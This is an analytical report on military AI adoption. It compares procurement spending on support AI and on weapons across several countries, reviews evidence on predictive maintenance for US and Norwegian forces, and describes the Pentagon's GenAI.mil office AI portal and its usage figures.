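The logistics line, a quarter of the money at $13.53 billion, pays for places and containers for keeping drones supplied. It doesn't describe software that plans deliveries or vehicles that make them, and many of the drones it would sustain are weapons. Counting the full amount as support AI would therefore be very generous.

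Weapons account for more money even on that generous count, with about $31 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Support exceeds weapons, at $17.85 billion to $16.85 billion, only if one excludes the counter-drone money as defensive and adds force generation to logistics. That grouping is hard to justify, because an interceptor uses force whatever it is protecting.

The "asset purchases" line could include some cargo robots, but officials' statements about the programme point mainly to weapons. The request includes mass purchases of small aerial drones, including one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator said that the autonomous warfare group would lead on the larger ones. Oliverio reported that Hegseth told an army conference in October that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds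 of thousands of one-way attack systems this year. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion also covers maintenance, training and sustainment, and that the group could take up to five years to spend it.

Drone Dominance accounts for just over half of a $102.5 billion request for autonomy and AI. Another $46 billion would build computing infrastructure, which could run payroll or targeting software. The smallest item, at $500 million, is the only one in this part of the request that mentions AI for maintenance. It also covers cyber operations, intelligence reporting and manufacturing, so maintenance would receive less than half a percent of the total.

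This is strong evidence of where the Pentagon wants to put new money, but weaker evidence of where it uses AI. A forecasting program may cost little to run across a fleet of trucks, whereas a force that uses one-way drones has to keep buying them. Spending figures will nearly always give more weight to hardware than to software, and more to single-use weapons than to equipment that lasts.

### American ground robots

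Ground robots take up a tiny part of American military spending. The Pentagon committed more than $115 million to them in fiscal 2026, according to *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026). *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, attributes the figure to public records and data from GovTribe, a company that tracks government contracts. Congress had authorised about fifteen times as much, $1.7 billion, for small aerial drones in 2026 (Seward, 2026). Some of those drones only take pictures, so this isn't purely a comparison between support and weapons.

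The $115 million pays for more than supply robots. UNITED24 Media describes contracts worth about half of it, and none of that money is for logistics alone. Overland AI, an American company, won more than $34 million for autonomous breaching, which means clearing a way through obstacles such as minefields so that troops can attack. The Marine Corps and the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment are spending nearly $25 million on more than a dozen of the company's IBEX vehicles for logistics and counter-drone missions, and the contracts give no breakdown between the two.

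The Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles in June 2026. The contract was for air defence and worth nearly $20 million (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). It may overlap with the IBEX purchase, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice. An air defence unit might also use such a vehicle only to carry ammunition.

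Army supply robots were further behind. In August the Army chose six companies to build prototypes for what it calls the Infantry Last Tactical Mile, with an assessment due in early 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026). This source, an investor's website, is weak. It also says that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 list of major weapons includes no established ground-robot programme, but that list might not cover supply robots.

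In this small American sample, an air defence vehicle reached production before the supply robot. One would expect the reverse if support roles were the easy way to introduce autonomy into the military.

### Ukrainian orders

Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to Croxton's reporting. That is a very large order for ground robots, but it is small by the standards of Ukraine's drone industry. Steckler writes that Ukraine and Russia each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a camera, often into a target. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million of these drones that year, roughly 200 for each ground robot in the 2026 orders. The two figures cover different periods, and planned purchases may not all be delivered, but these differences could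 not plausibly account for such a large gap.

The gap is smaller when measured in money, but weapons still lead. In April 2026 SOFX reported 19 contracts for ground robots worth 11 billion hryvnia, or about $250 million. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 per ground robot, which would put the 22,000 orders at $220 million to $660 million. The article is about a robot with a heavy machine gun, so a cargo model may cost less. The 2025 plan for first-person-view drones came to more than 100 billion hryvnia, or about $2.5 billion, which is between four and eleven times the amount for ground robots.

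SOFX's April headline put the number of robots ordered at 25,000, more than the later total for all seven months. The most likely explanation is that officials announced a target before signing all the contracts. Units can also obtain robots outside the ministry's central contracts by trading in points on an online market called Brave1. They earn the points for drone strikes, reconnaissance and ground-robot missions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). It is unclear whether the 22,000 includes robots obtained this way.

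The orders also do not separate cargo robots from armed ones. Most of the work is probably supply and evacuation, but a robot's job can change after delivery. Because many of the robots and drones are remotely controlled, the comparison is weak evidence of which of the two uses more AI.

### Chinese tenders

China publishes some of its military tenders and contract awards. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 published contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese army and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. It is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim because it sorted the contracts by purpose.

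Roughly a third of the contracts were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, the largest category. Intelligence and surveillance came second, followed by predictive maintenance and logistics with about a tenth. Only a few percent were for automatic target recognition.

Maintenance and logistics had more contracts than target recognition, but this doesn't settle whether support or weapons led, because the autonomous vehicle category mixes drones that might strike, scout or carry things. The study does rule out the idea that support dominated these purchases. Even if a good part of the vehicles were for transport, maintenance and logistics by themselves made up a modest share.

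The sample covers eight months of 2020, before armies began buying large language models, and includes only the records China chose to publish. If Chinese officials are more willing to advertise a warehouse system than a missile seeker, the true share of support contracts is lower than a tenth. Counting contracts also gives a small software licence the same weight as a fleet of drones.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a later CSET study, uses a much larger sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, mainly to identify which companies and universities supply the army. A list of suppliers doesn't show whether the 2020 shares have changed, because a university that wins a contract may be working on spare parts or on missile guidance.

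### British and European records

British and European records add examples but no usable totals. The British government's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors to weapons, by 2027. The government put its cost at more than £1 billion. British spending on support AI is harder to total because it is spread over many programmes and IT contracts.

The European Defence Fund sorts its calls for projects by subject, such as ground combat, medical response and digital transformation, and AI can appear under any of them. The fund's predecessor spent about €30 million on iMUGS, a project to develop a modular ground robot. The robot was meant to do different jobs with different equipment, so classifying the whole grant as either support or weapons would be arbitrary.

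### The four measures together

Support does best when measured by number of users. By February 2026 more than a million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service for everyday work, while the targeting system Maven had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. The difference is too large for the gap in dates to explain. But a user may be someone who logged in once to edit an email, and some of the million work in intelligence or operations. User counts also don't measure effect, and approving targets in Maven can have far more effect than summarising documents, even when far fewer people do it.

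In Ukraine, attack drones fly more missions than ground robots carry out. Ground robots had completed about 112,000 missions in 2026 by early September, according to Nexithon Technologies. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian drones made about 820,000 hits confirmed on video in 2025. At their August pace of 25,143 missions a month, ground robots would complete only about 300,000 in a year. The count of hits also understates the use of attack drones, because it leaves out every flight that missed.

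It also isn't certain that all the ground-robot missions were support. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted just over 7,500 "combat and logistical" missions in January. Nexithon Technologies gives 7,511 for the same month and calls them logistics and evacuation missions. Either there were almost no combat missions that month, or Nexithon's description leaves them out.

| Measure | Record | Support | Weapons | Leader | What is missing |
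|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | US request, fiscal 2027 (Department of War) | $13.5 billion for drone logistics | About $31 billion for drones and counter-drone systems | Weapons | Classified detail; support software bought as IT; approval by Congress |
| Money | US ground robots, fiscal 2026 (UNITED24 Media) | Unknown share of $115 million | Unknown share of $115 million | Unclear | Purpose of about half the money |
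| Money | Ukraine: robots, 2026 (SOFX, Small Wars Journal); drones, 2025 (defence ministry) | $220–660 million for ground robots | About $2.5 billion for first-person-view drones | Weapons | Robots by purpose; drone orders for 2026 |
| Contracts | China, April to November 2020 (Fedasiuk and colleagues) | About a tenth for maintenance and logistics | A few percent for target recognition; unknown share of vehicles | Unclear | Secret contracts; purpose of the vehicles; later years |
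| Projects | US, April 2021 (GAO) | Unknown share of 685 | Unknown share of 685 | Unclear | Classified projects; operation and maintenance funding |
| Users | US, 2025–26 (Pentagon statements) | More than 1 million on GenAI.mil | Just over 20,000 on Maven | Support | How often people use each system, and for what |
| Missions | Ukraine: robots, 2026 (Nexithon Technologies); drones, 2025 (Zelenskyy) | About 112,000 by ground robots | About 820,000 confirmed hits by drones | Weapons | Combat missions by ground robots; drone flights that missed |

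The ranking changes with the measure, so it is wrong to say without qualification that support is the main way AI enters armed forces. But most people in the American military who use AI probably first encounter it in office work. The figures in the money and mission rows are weaker evidence against the broader claim than their size suggests, because they combine AI with remote control and ordinary hardware.

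The word "enters" also implies a sequence, which the rows can't show because each is a snapshot. An army might have started with repair forecasts and moved on to drones, or the reverse, and its 2026 totals would be the same. Establishing the order would require dated records of first use from the same army, sorted by purpose, and the 2020 Chinese sample is too short to provide them.

### Faster buying and the checks it may shorten

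Governments are also changing how they buy. Goussac and Boulanin divide the usual procurement cycle into six phases: decide what the force needs, write the technical requirements, invite offers, choose a supplier, manage the contract and delivery, and review the result. This can take decades for a fighter aircraft. AI companies work in weeks or months and keep changing the product after the sale, so a slow buyer may receive software that is already out of date. Their study examines three countries that have tried to speed up procurement.

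Ukraine has gone furthest in letting units choose their own equipment. Early in the war it relied on imports, donations and civilian products. It later shifted to domestic manufacturers, although many of their components are still foreign. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1 to connect companies, investors and soldiers. Units buy directly from Brave1's online market, which lists more than 1,000 products, from autonomous drones and ground robots to surveillance software. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but little is public about how that works. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it doesn't intend to propose rules for AI in defence, because it wants to innovate quickly.

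The United States has created faster ways to buy military technology alongside its normal procurement system. In 2015 it opened an office to buy commercial technology from Silicon Valley. In August 2023 it launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The autonomous warfare group has since absorbed the program. Replicator used a type of agreement that avoids the lengthy federal purchasing regulations. The Pentagon said its rules on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI still applied. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how officials would fit the required testing and approvals into the shorter schedule.

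Britain has kept its existing procurement system, but since 2024 it has limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. The armed forces are supposed to take a basic working version early and improve it, instead of waiting for a perfect one. Experts challenge assumptions at the start, but the procurement model has no explanation of how Britain's promises on responsible AI fit in. The Ministry of Defence has added checks outside that model. Each command has a senior officer for responsible AI, and a pilot launched in November 2025 tests AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability and security.

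Fast procurement puts several checks at risk. When a supplier helps to define the need or a unit picks from a catalogue, it is easy to skip asking whether the force needs the product at all. Tight deadlines also leave less time for independent testing. Engineers can't verify a machine-learning system as thoroughly as a mechanical part, so they depend on simulations and field trials, and a buyer without enough time for these may trust the supplier's own results. Fewer formal decision points also give lawyers and safety engineers fewer chances to object.

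Those are risks, and Goussac and Boulanin don't show that any of the three countries skipped a required check. They say it is difficult to establish how states apply their commitments in practice. They also argue that buying in repeated small steps can help, provided that someone is accountable for a decision at each step. A flaw is cheaper to fix if it appears in the first hundred robots, before the army has accepted ten thousand.

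Their study leaves out logistics, but support equipment is bought through the same channels. Brave1 sells ground robots alongside attack drones. According to Nexithon Technologies, the Army's six supply-robot companies are working under "other transaction" agreements, which also fall outside the normal purchasing regulations. The loss of testing matters most for unarmed robots, because a weapons review is unlikely to make up for it. If the buyer relies on the manufacturer's claim that a robot can return on its own when the enemy jams its signal, that claim may first be independently tested while the robot is carrying a wounded soldier.

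## Predicting repairs and spare parts

Repair forecasting is a good test of whether support AI works once an armed force has it, which procurement records can't show. American forces have worked on it for more than twenty years, and auditors have examined the results. The Pentagon told its services to begin in 2002, a decade before its first directive on autonomous weapons, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022). The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems, so even small improvements would be worth a lot. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI suits tasks with clear goals and plentiful data, and repair forecasting has a clear goal and should have plenty of data.

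### From sensor reading to spare part

A mechanic can time a repair in three ways. The first is to wait until a tyre bursts. The second is to change it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. The third, predictive maintenance, uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when a particular tyre will fail, so the mechanic can change it shortly before. GAO notes that predictive maintenance doesn't always require AI.

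The process starts with data, such as heat and vibration readings from sensors on a helicopter gearbox, and repair logs that record what broke, when it broke and what mechanics replaced. The US Navy went from one reading an hour to one a second on some ship equipment, 3,600 times as many, but ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore.

Analysts then clean the data, partly by matching each part's sensor readings to its repair history. Small habits can distort the records. For example, Army pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements, so parts look more worn than they are and mechanics service them too early.

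The cleaned data go into a model. Garred, Waage and Hemnes (2024), in *Anvendelse av kunstig intelligens i Forsvarets logistikkorganisasjon*, a study of AI for Norway's defence logistics organisation, describe three kinds:

- A fault classifier learns from past failures which readings go with which fault.
- A wear model estimates remaining useful life, meaning how many more cycles of use a part has before it fails. This suits batteries, whose performance declines measurably, better than whole vehicles.
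- An anomaly detector sorts readings into groups and picks out unusual ones. It needs no record of failures, but an expert has to work out whether an unusual reading means a fault.

Anomaly detectors are useful to armed forces because good maintenance prevents the very failures that the other models need to learn from.

When a model's estimate crosses a set threshold, the software sends an alert. A mechanic decides whether to inspect the part, replace it or leave it alone. Replacing it requires a spare at the right base, which someone may have had to order months earlier. Someone should then examine the removed part and record whether it was failing. Without that record, no one can tell whether the replacement prevented a failure or wasted a good part, because the part didn't break in either case.

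### When to replace a part that still works

The basic decision rule is to replace a part early when

p × C_u > C_p

Here p is the probability that the part will fail before the next convenient chance to replace it. C_u is the cost of an unplanned failure, including damage to other parts and lost missions. C_p is the cost of a planned replacement, including the old part's remaining useful life. If a planned replacement costs $10,000 and an unplanned failure costs $100,000, the mechanic should replace the part once p exceeds 10 percent. For a gearbox whose failure could kill the crew, a much lower probability is enough.

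A good model for predicting part failures can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 identical parts, of which 20 are about to fail. If the model correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, it produces 49 false alerts and only 16 correct ones.

| | About to fail | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
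| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alerts are right, or about one in four. The model flags 80 percent of the failing parts and only 5 percent of the healthy ones, but there are so many more healthy parts that the false alerts outnumber the correct ones.

The model may still be worth using. At the prices above, 20 unplanned failures would cost $2 million without the model. Using it would cost $1.05 million, made up of $650,000 to replace all 65 flagged parts and $400,000 for the four missed failures. But if an unplanned failure costs only $30,000, using the model raises the total from $600,000 to $770,000. The model breaks even when an unplanned failure costs just over four times as much as a planned replacement.

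The model also increases demand for spares. Mechanics who act on every alert use 69 parts in the short run instead of 20, unless a quick inspection lets them leave healthy parts in place.

One airline told GAO that more than 95 percent of its alerts were valid. To match that rate while still catching 16 failures, the model in the example would have to flag none of the 980 healthy parts. The airline may have better sensors or staff who screen the alerts, or it may count an alert as valid whenever the part is worn.

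### What American forces report

The savings and other improvements in the table are the services' own figures, as GAO collected them in 2022.

| Equipment | Reported result | Scale and period |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided; parts costs down 16% | Six years |
| Army CH-47 Chinook helicopters | $24 million avoided; parts costs down 23% | Six years for the parts figure |
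| Army trucks and other wheeled vehicles | $24 million avoided | About 2,500 vehicles, six years |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million avoided; an estimated 29 emergency landings prevented | Five fiscal years for the savings |
| Navy F/A-18 family of jets | $110 million avoided; about 80% fewer episodes of pilots impaired by lack of oxygen or pressure changes | About 400 aircraft for the savings, from 2019 |
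| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | Downtime down 32%; maintenance hours down 69% | 18 months |
| Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million saved | Ten aircraft, two years |
| Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million avoided | Eight aircraft, under two years |

The Army also credits forecasting with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. In one case, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. The Apache case is persuasive because it concerns a specific fault in a specific part.

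The totals for whole fleets are weaker evidence, because an avoided cost depends on what officials think would have happened otherwise. On the C-5, forecasting eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled work, which puts the saving at more than $14,000 an hour. Most of that can't be mechanics' wages, so it must reflect parts or the assumed cost of a breakdown.

The Navy's forecasting tool may not account for all of the drop in pilot episodes. Episodes rose from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017, and the Navy introduced the tool in 2019. After such a high peak, some of the later drop might have happened anyway, and any other fix to the aircraft could also have contributed.

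Army aviation officials told GAO that they had neither a specific metric nor enough historical data to show that forecasting had improved readiness. A stronger test would compare similar aircraft over the same period, with mechanics using forecasts on only some of them. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that none of the services regularly replaced parts because of a forecast. Some of the savings came from the simpler step of adjusting fixed maintenance schedules using data on actual wear.

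GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine, mostly by naming lead offices and writing plans. Of the seven still open, six concern measuring or monitoring results in the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps. The Navy has done better, with annual reporting and a dashboard for its programme. The other three services have therefore been expanding predictive maintenance for years without an agreed way to tell whether it works.

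### PANDA and the Air Force

The Air Force's main tool is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA. Its Rapid Sustainment Office developed it with the software company C3 AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force’s AI-Powered Toolkit Designated as System of Record for Condition-Based Maintenance*. In May 2023 the service made PANDA its "system of record", or official tool, for predictive maintenance, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (2023).

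PANDA works in two ways, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*. It analyses a component's failure history, and it uses an aircraft's sensor readings to detect that a component is wearing out or about to fail. The forecasts also let supply staff send parts forward before a unit asks for them.

The number of aircraft types covered is a poor guide to what mechanics use. In July 2020 the Air Force was adding 12 types to the failure-history programme, including the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the C-17 transport, as Host (2020) reported for the defence publisher Janes. But GAO found that the service was introducing forecasts for only a small number of components on each type. In the summer of 2026 the officer in charge of bombers said that AI-enabled maintenance would reach the B-52 portfolio within the next year, though he may have meant newer tools than those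 in the 2020 programme.

The Air Force has looked for ways to improve its use of PANDA, through a team that finished work in November 2023, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *ATAC seeks to improve the utilization of PANDA* (2023). In May 2025 C3 AI won a contract modification worth $350 million to expand the system. The company's chief technology officer said PANDA could raise aircraft availability by "up to 25 percent", according to ExecutiveGov. That is the vendor's estimate, and nobody has shown that PANDA has achieved it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force's New Sustainment Plan* describes the service's readiness rates as "stubbornly low". Ageing aircraft and scarce parts could explain this even if PANDA's forecasts were excellent.

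Most of the Air Force's AI work on maintenance and supply still consisted of experiments or market research in August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Forecasting software was already in use for the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. Garred and colleagues note that in 2019 the service hoped to have some form of predictive maintenance on all its systems by the end of 2022.

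The largest recent saving comes from a tool that airmen helped to build for the C-130J transport. The Advanced Maintenance Analytics and Troubleshooting System (AMATS) uses the aircraft's fault data to identify what broke and why, and to forecast when it might break again. It has saved $180 million in maintenance costs, according to *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026). Before AMATS, airmen often relied on what they call "swaptronics", which means replacing the part most likely to have failed, then the next most likely, until the fault goes away. Many of these parts cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a large saving is plausible. But much of it may come from diagnosing existing faults, which is easier than predicting new ones.

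The Marine Corps is also still adding AI tools, including one its Osprey squadrons got in October 2026 after lawmakers questioned the aircraft's plummeting readiness rates (Seck, 2026, *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates*).

### A fairer comparison, on the A-10C

The think tank RAND ran a better-controlled test. When an Air Force unit deploys, it takes a kit of spare parts meant to last 30 days. Too many parts waste money, and too few leave aircraft grounded. According to a summary in Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024), the Air Force's software chooses the kit by predicting failures, working out which parts would run short, estimating how many aircraft would still be available, and then comparing the benefits of adding different parts.

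In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) compared machine learning with the existing software for predicting part failures, which assumes that failures follow a particular probability distribution. They trained several models on historical data for the A-10C attack aircraft. The existing software predicted the failures of many parts poorly. Machine learning did better, and the resulting spare-parts kits were much more cost-effective.

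But when Zhang and colleagues updated the old method with data, it performed nearly as well as the AI model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from using real failure records, and the rest from machine learning. The test covered only one type of aircraft and used past data, and no unit took a kit chosen by AI to war.

Another study improved forecasts without changing the type of model. The Air Force predicts demand for parts from flying hours, but on certain aircraft demand follows the number of flights more closely, according to *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements*. This makes sense for parts that wear mainly during take-off and landing.

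Zhang and colleagues recommend using AI to predict failures but not to decide which depot should send which part to which base. Dividing the failure records among many depots and bases would leave too few in each group for a model to learn from.

### Norway's smaller fleet

Norway's armed forces, which have a smaller budget than the American military, spent about 3.5 billion kroner on maintenance in 2016, roughly 7 percent of the defence budget. Repairs after something has broken account for about 80 percent of the maintenance cost of land equipment. Fixed service intervals are partly based on experience with equipment from decades ago. Garred and colleagues recommend making predictive maintenance a priority.

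However, they rate the logistics organisation's readiness for AI as low. Some maintenance logs are handwritten, and few follow a standard format. Many vehicles and ships come with sensors, but the data is largely unused or kept in separate systems. Staff at the supply depots record on paper the items they collect, then enter them in a computer. The main exception is Norway's use of predictive maintenance on the F-35 fighter.

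The study doesn't calculate what AI would save in Norway, and it found few studies of how AI-based forecasting affects costs anywhere. Uptake, which sells such models, reported a 12 percent cut in maintenance costs in the American defence sector. Evidence from civilian stock forecasting looks stronger. Across six forecasting competitions, machine learning reduced errors by an average of 40 percent compared with traditional methods. But the best result came from a German chain of chemist's shops, where goods sell quickly and leave a long record, whereas Norwegian military stores hold a wide range of slow-moving items.

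A navy with only a handful of ships of one class also has fewer failures to learn from and a smaller bill to reduce, so it can't estimate its savings by simply scaling down the American figures. Garred and colleagues suggest starting with two or three pilot projects, and possibly sharing the cost with other Nordic countries that use the same equipment.

Elsewhere in Europe, arguments for predictive maintenance often rely on expected benefits. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, says the practice extends the life of armoured vehicles but gives no measurements.

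### Why a correct forecast may change nothing

Poor records have long made repairs and spare parts hard to predict. In *Estimating Requirements for Aircraft Recoverable Spares and Depot Repair* (1993), Abell, Carter and colleagues called for a massive effort to clean up the Air Force's database of spare-part requirements. Three decades later, Zhang and colleagues still had to extract maintenance data by hand through drop-down lists and nested menus. They concluded that AI was practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force built a better data system.

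Sometimes the data exist but a military has no right to them. The Air Force believed the C-130J could largely diagnose itself, so it didn't buy access to detailed system data when it first bought the aircraft. But Roza reports that even the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, couldn't predict some of the errors that appeared, and airmen were left with something like a car's "check engine" light.

A forecast is also useless if no spare part is available. The Air Force chose certain components of its KC-135 tanker for forecasting because it had enough replacements, but after three years it had none left. The Rapid Sustainment Office, which runs PANDA, had no authority to increase the stock of spares. Supply rules are another obstacle, because a unit normally has to hand in a broken part to get a new one, and acting on a forecast means handing in a part that still works. Pilot projects needed special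 exceptions.

Mechanics may also ignore the alerts, sometimes with good reason. During the Navy's first demonstration aboard the destroyer USS Mason, the crew didn't act on them, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second demonstration, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on alerts more often. Civilian repair companies have similar trouble, according to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*. If three in four alerts are false, a mechanic with a backlog will reasonably repair the broken aircraft first.

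Staffing rules can give units another reason to hold back. The services use maintenance hours to decide how many mechanics a unit needs, so a unit that saves time can lose posts. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting tasks such as oil changes, and the Army had to exempt it from staff cuts.

The forecasts would be even less reliable in war. Aircraft would fly more often, in different conditions and with battle damage, and peacetime records contain little of this. Garred and colleagues say that peacetime data can't predict demand in a crisis or war. Zhang and colleagues are slightly more hopeful because they think regular retraining could help a model adapt once fighting begins.

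### What weapons could reuse

Very little of a model that predicts equipment failures can be reused in a weapon. A gearbox model, for example, estimates the probability of failure from readings such as heat and vibration. It isn't trained on pictures of tanks, so it can't recognise one. Targeting software also uses classification and anomaly detection, but these are general methods with a long civilian history, so the overlap doesn't show that maintenance work made a difference to weapons development.

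Data links, secure storage, contracts and staff who know how to get software approved are easier to reuse than the model itself, and could all serve other military projects. The Pentagon's joint AI centre, which began with maintenance projects, is worth examining for this kind of reuse.

The forecasts have a more direct connection to the use of force. Suppose one bomber's hydraulic pump has a 30 percent chance of failing this week. A mechanic can use that number to decide whether to replace the pump, and a mission planner can use it to decide whether to send a different bomber. The Air Force intends the second use. Its description of the maintenance programme behind PANDA lists the ability to "select/deploy the most reliable force package" during mission planning as one benefit. Mission planning is part of command and control, so a forecast used this way no longer just supports maintenance,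 even though the software is the same.

Readiness models can also inform larger decisions. *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (Myers, 2022) describes a model that predicts the effects of a single deployment up to three years later. A commander could use such a forecast to decide whether to send a ship now or keep it for a later crisis.

This is a documented link between maintenance data and decisions about force, but it is not a transfer into weapons or targeting. Choosing which aircraft will fly is different from choosing what they will attack, and commanders relied on readiness reports long before AI. The Air Force's stated aim doesn't show how often planners follow the forecasts. If they followed a model like the one in the example, about three in four of the aircraft they kept at home would be fit to fly.

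## Office software and general-purpose AI models

Unlike an AI model built for gearbox maintenance, a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) can summarise both invoices and intelligence reports without modification. This makes the line between support and combat harder to draw for office AI than for maintenance software.

### How a commercial model reaches a military desk

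In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agreement covered AI across the whole department rather than a single task. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts.

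The model then needs secure hosting. The Pentagon gives each cloud service an "Impact Level" based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), and Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. The company also needs a security clearance for classified work, and vetting Anthropic took 18 months. Even unclassified tools can arrive slowly. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026 that its model would join the Pentagon's portal, but staff couldn't use it there until 31 August.

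GenAI.mil is that portal. About 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can log in to it from government computers.

A commercial model hasn't been trained on a unit's own files, so the next step is to connect it to them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The model itself doesn't change, but the questions it can answer depend on what is in the collection. According to the Department of War, the Pentagon is connecting GenAI.mil to the data in GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents.

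The last step is to use models as agents, which have standing instructions and access to tools so that they can carry out a series of actions. Google added a feature for building agents to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026, as Kelly (2026) announced in *Gemini for Government*. Vincent gives filling out travel forms as an example of the repetitive tasks staff can hand to ChatGPT.

### Accounts and regular users

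The armed services had their own tools before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, and the Army had one called CamoGPT. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called the earlier tools "homebrew" and said about 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. But the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave the same number for December 2025, eleven months later (DefenseScoop, 2026), so the starting point for the growth figures is uncertain.

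GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform within two months.

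By 22 September 2026, 1.7 million people had used the portal. Mazol said about half a million of them were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. The other 1.2 million could range from weekly users to people who tried it once.

Other official figures are less consistent. Two days after Mazol's speech, the headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that number to a top Pentagon official. A platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had, so one figure must be out of date or count something else, such as sessions.

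In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the 1.5 million as daily users, which the number of prompts makes very unlikely. In late May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since launch, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or two a week. At one prompt each per working day, 1.5 million people would have sent 57 million in under eight weeks. Half a million people doing the same since launch would have sent almost that many by late May, even if nobody else had used the platform. Either regular use has grown a lot since then, or "nearly every day" overstates how often people use it.

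Half a million is still the best available estimate of GenAI.mil's regular users. The earlier totals, a million users for GenAI.mil and just over 20,000 for the targeting system Maven, suggested a ratio of about fifty to one. But Harper reported in September that Maven had passed 100,000 users, so GenAI.mil has about five times as many regular users as Maven has users in total.

### What people do with it

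The Pentagon hasn't published a breakdown of prompts by task, so the evidence consists of examples and stated purposes. The Department of War says ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The launch announcement quoted by MeriTalk also lists market research for buyers and supply chain management. A contracting sergeant at Fort Hood in Texas uses the portal to speed up contract support, and other staff use it to write job descriptions.

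DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) gives the most detailed example, from Jacob Glassman, another research official. A team that had lost staff owed Congress a report, and Glassman told them to do their best with GenAI.mil. A week later, they returned with what they called their best report in five years. This was the team's own judgment, and Glassman didn't identify the report. He also said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word.

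Glassman's account suggests two reasons for the rapid growth besides usefulness. The Pentagon had lost experienced people through a resignation programme, and leaders were pushing hard, "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil, as he put it. He doubted that use would ever reach 100 percent, because many employees are mechanics who don't sit at a computer all day.

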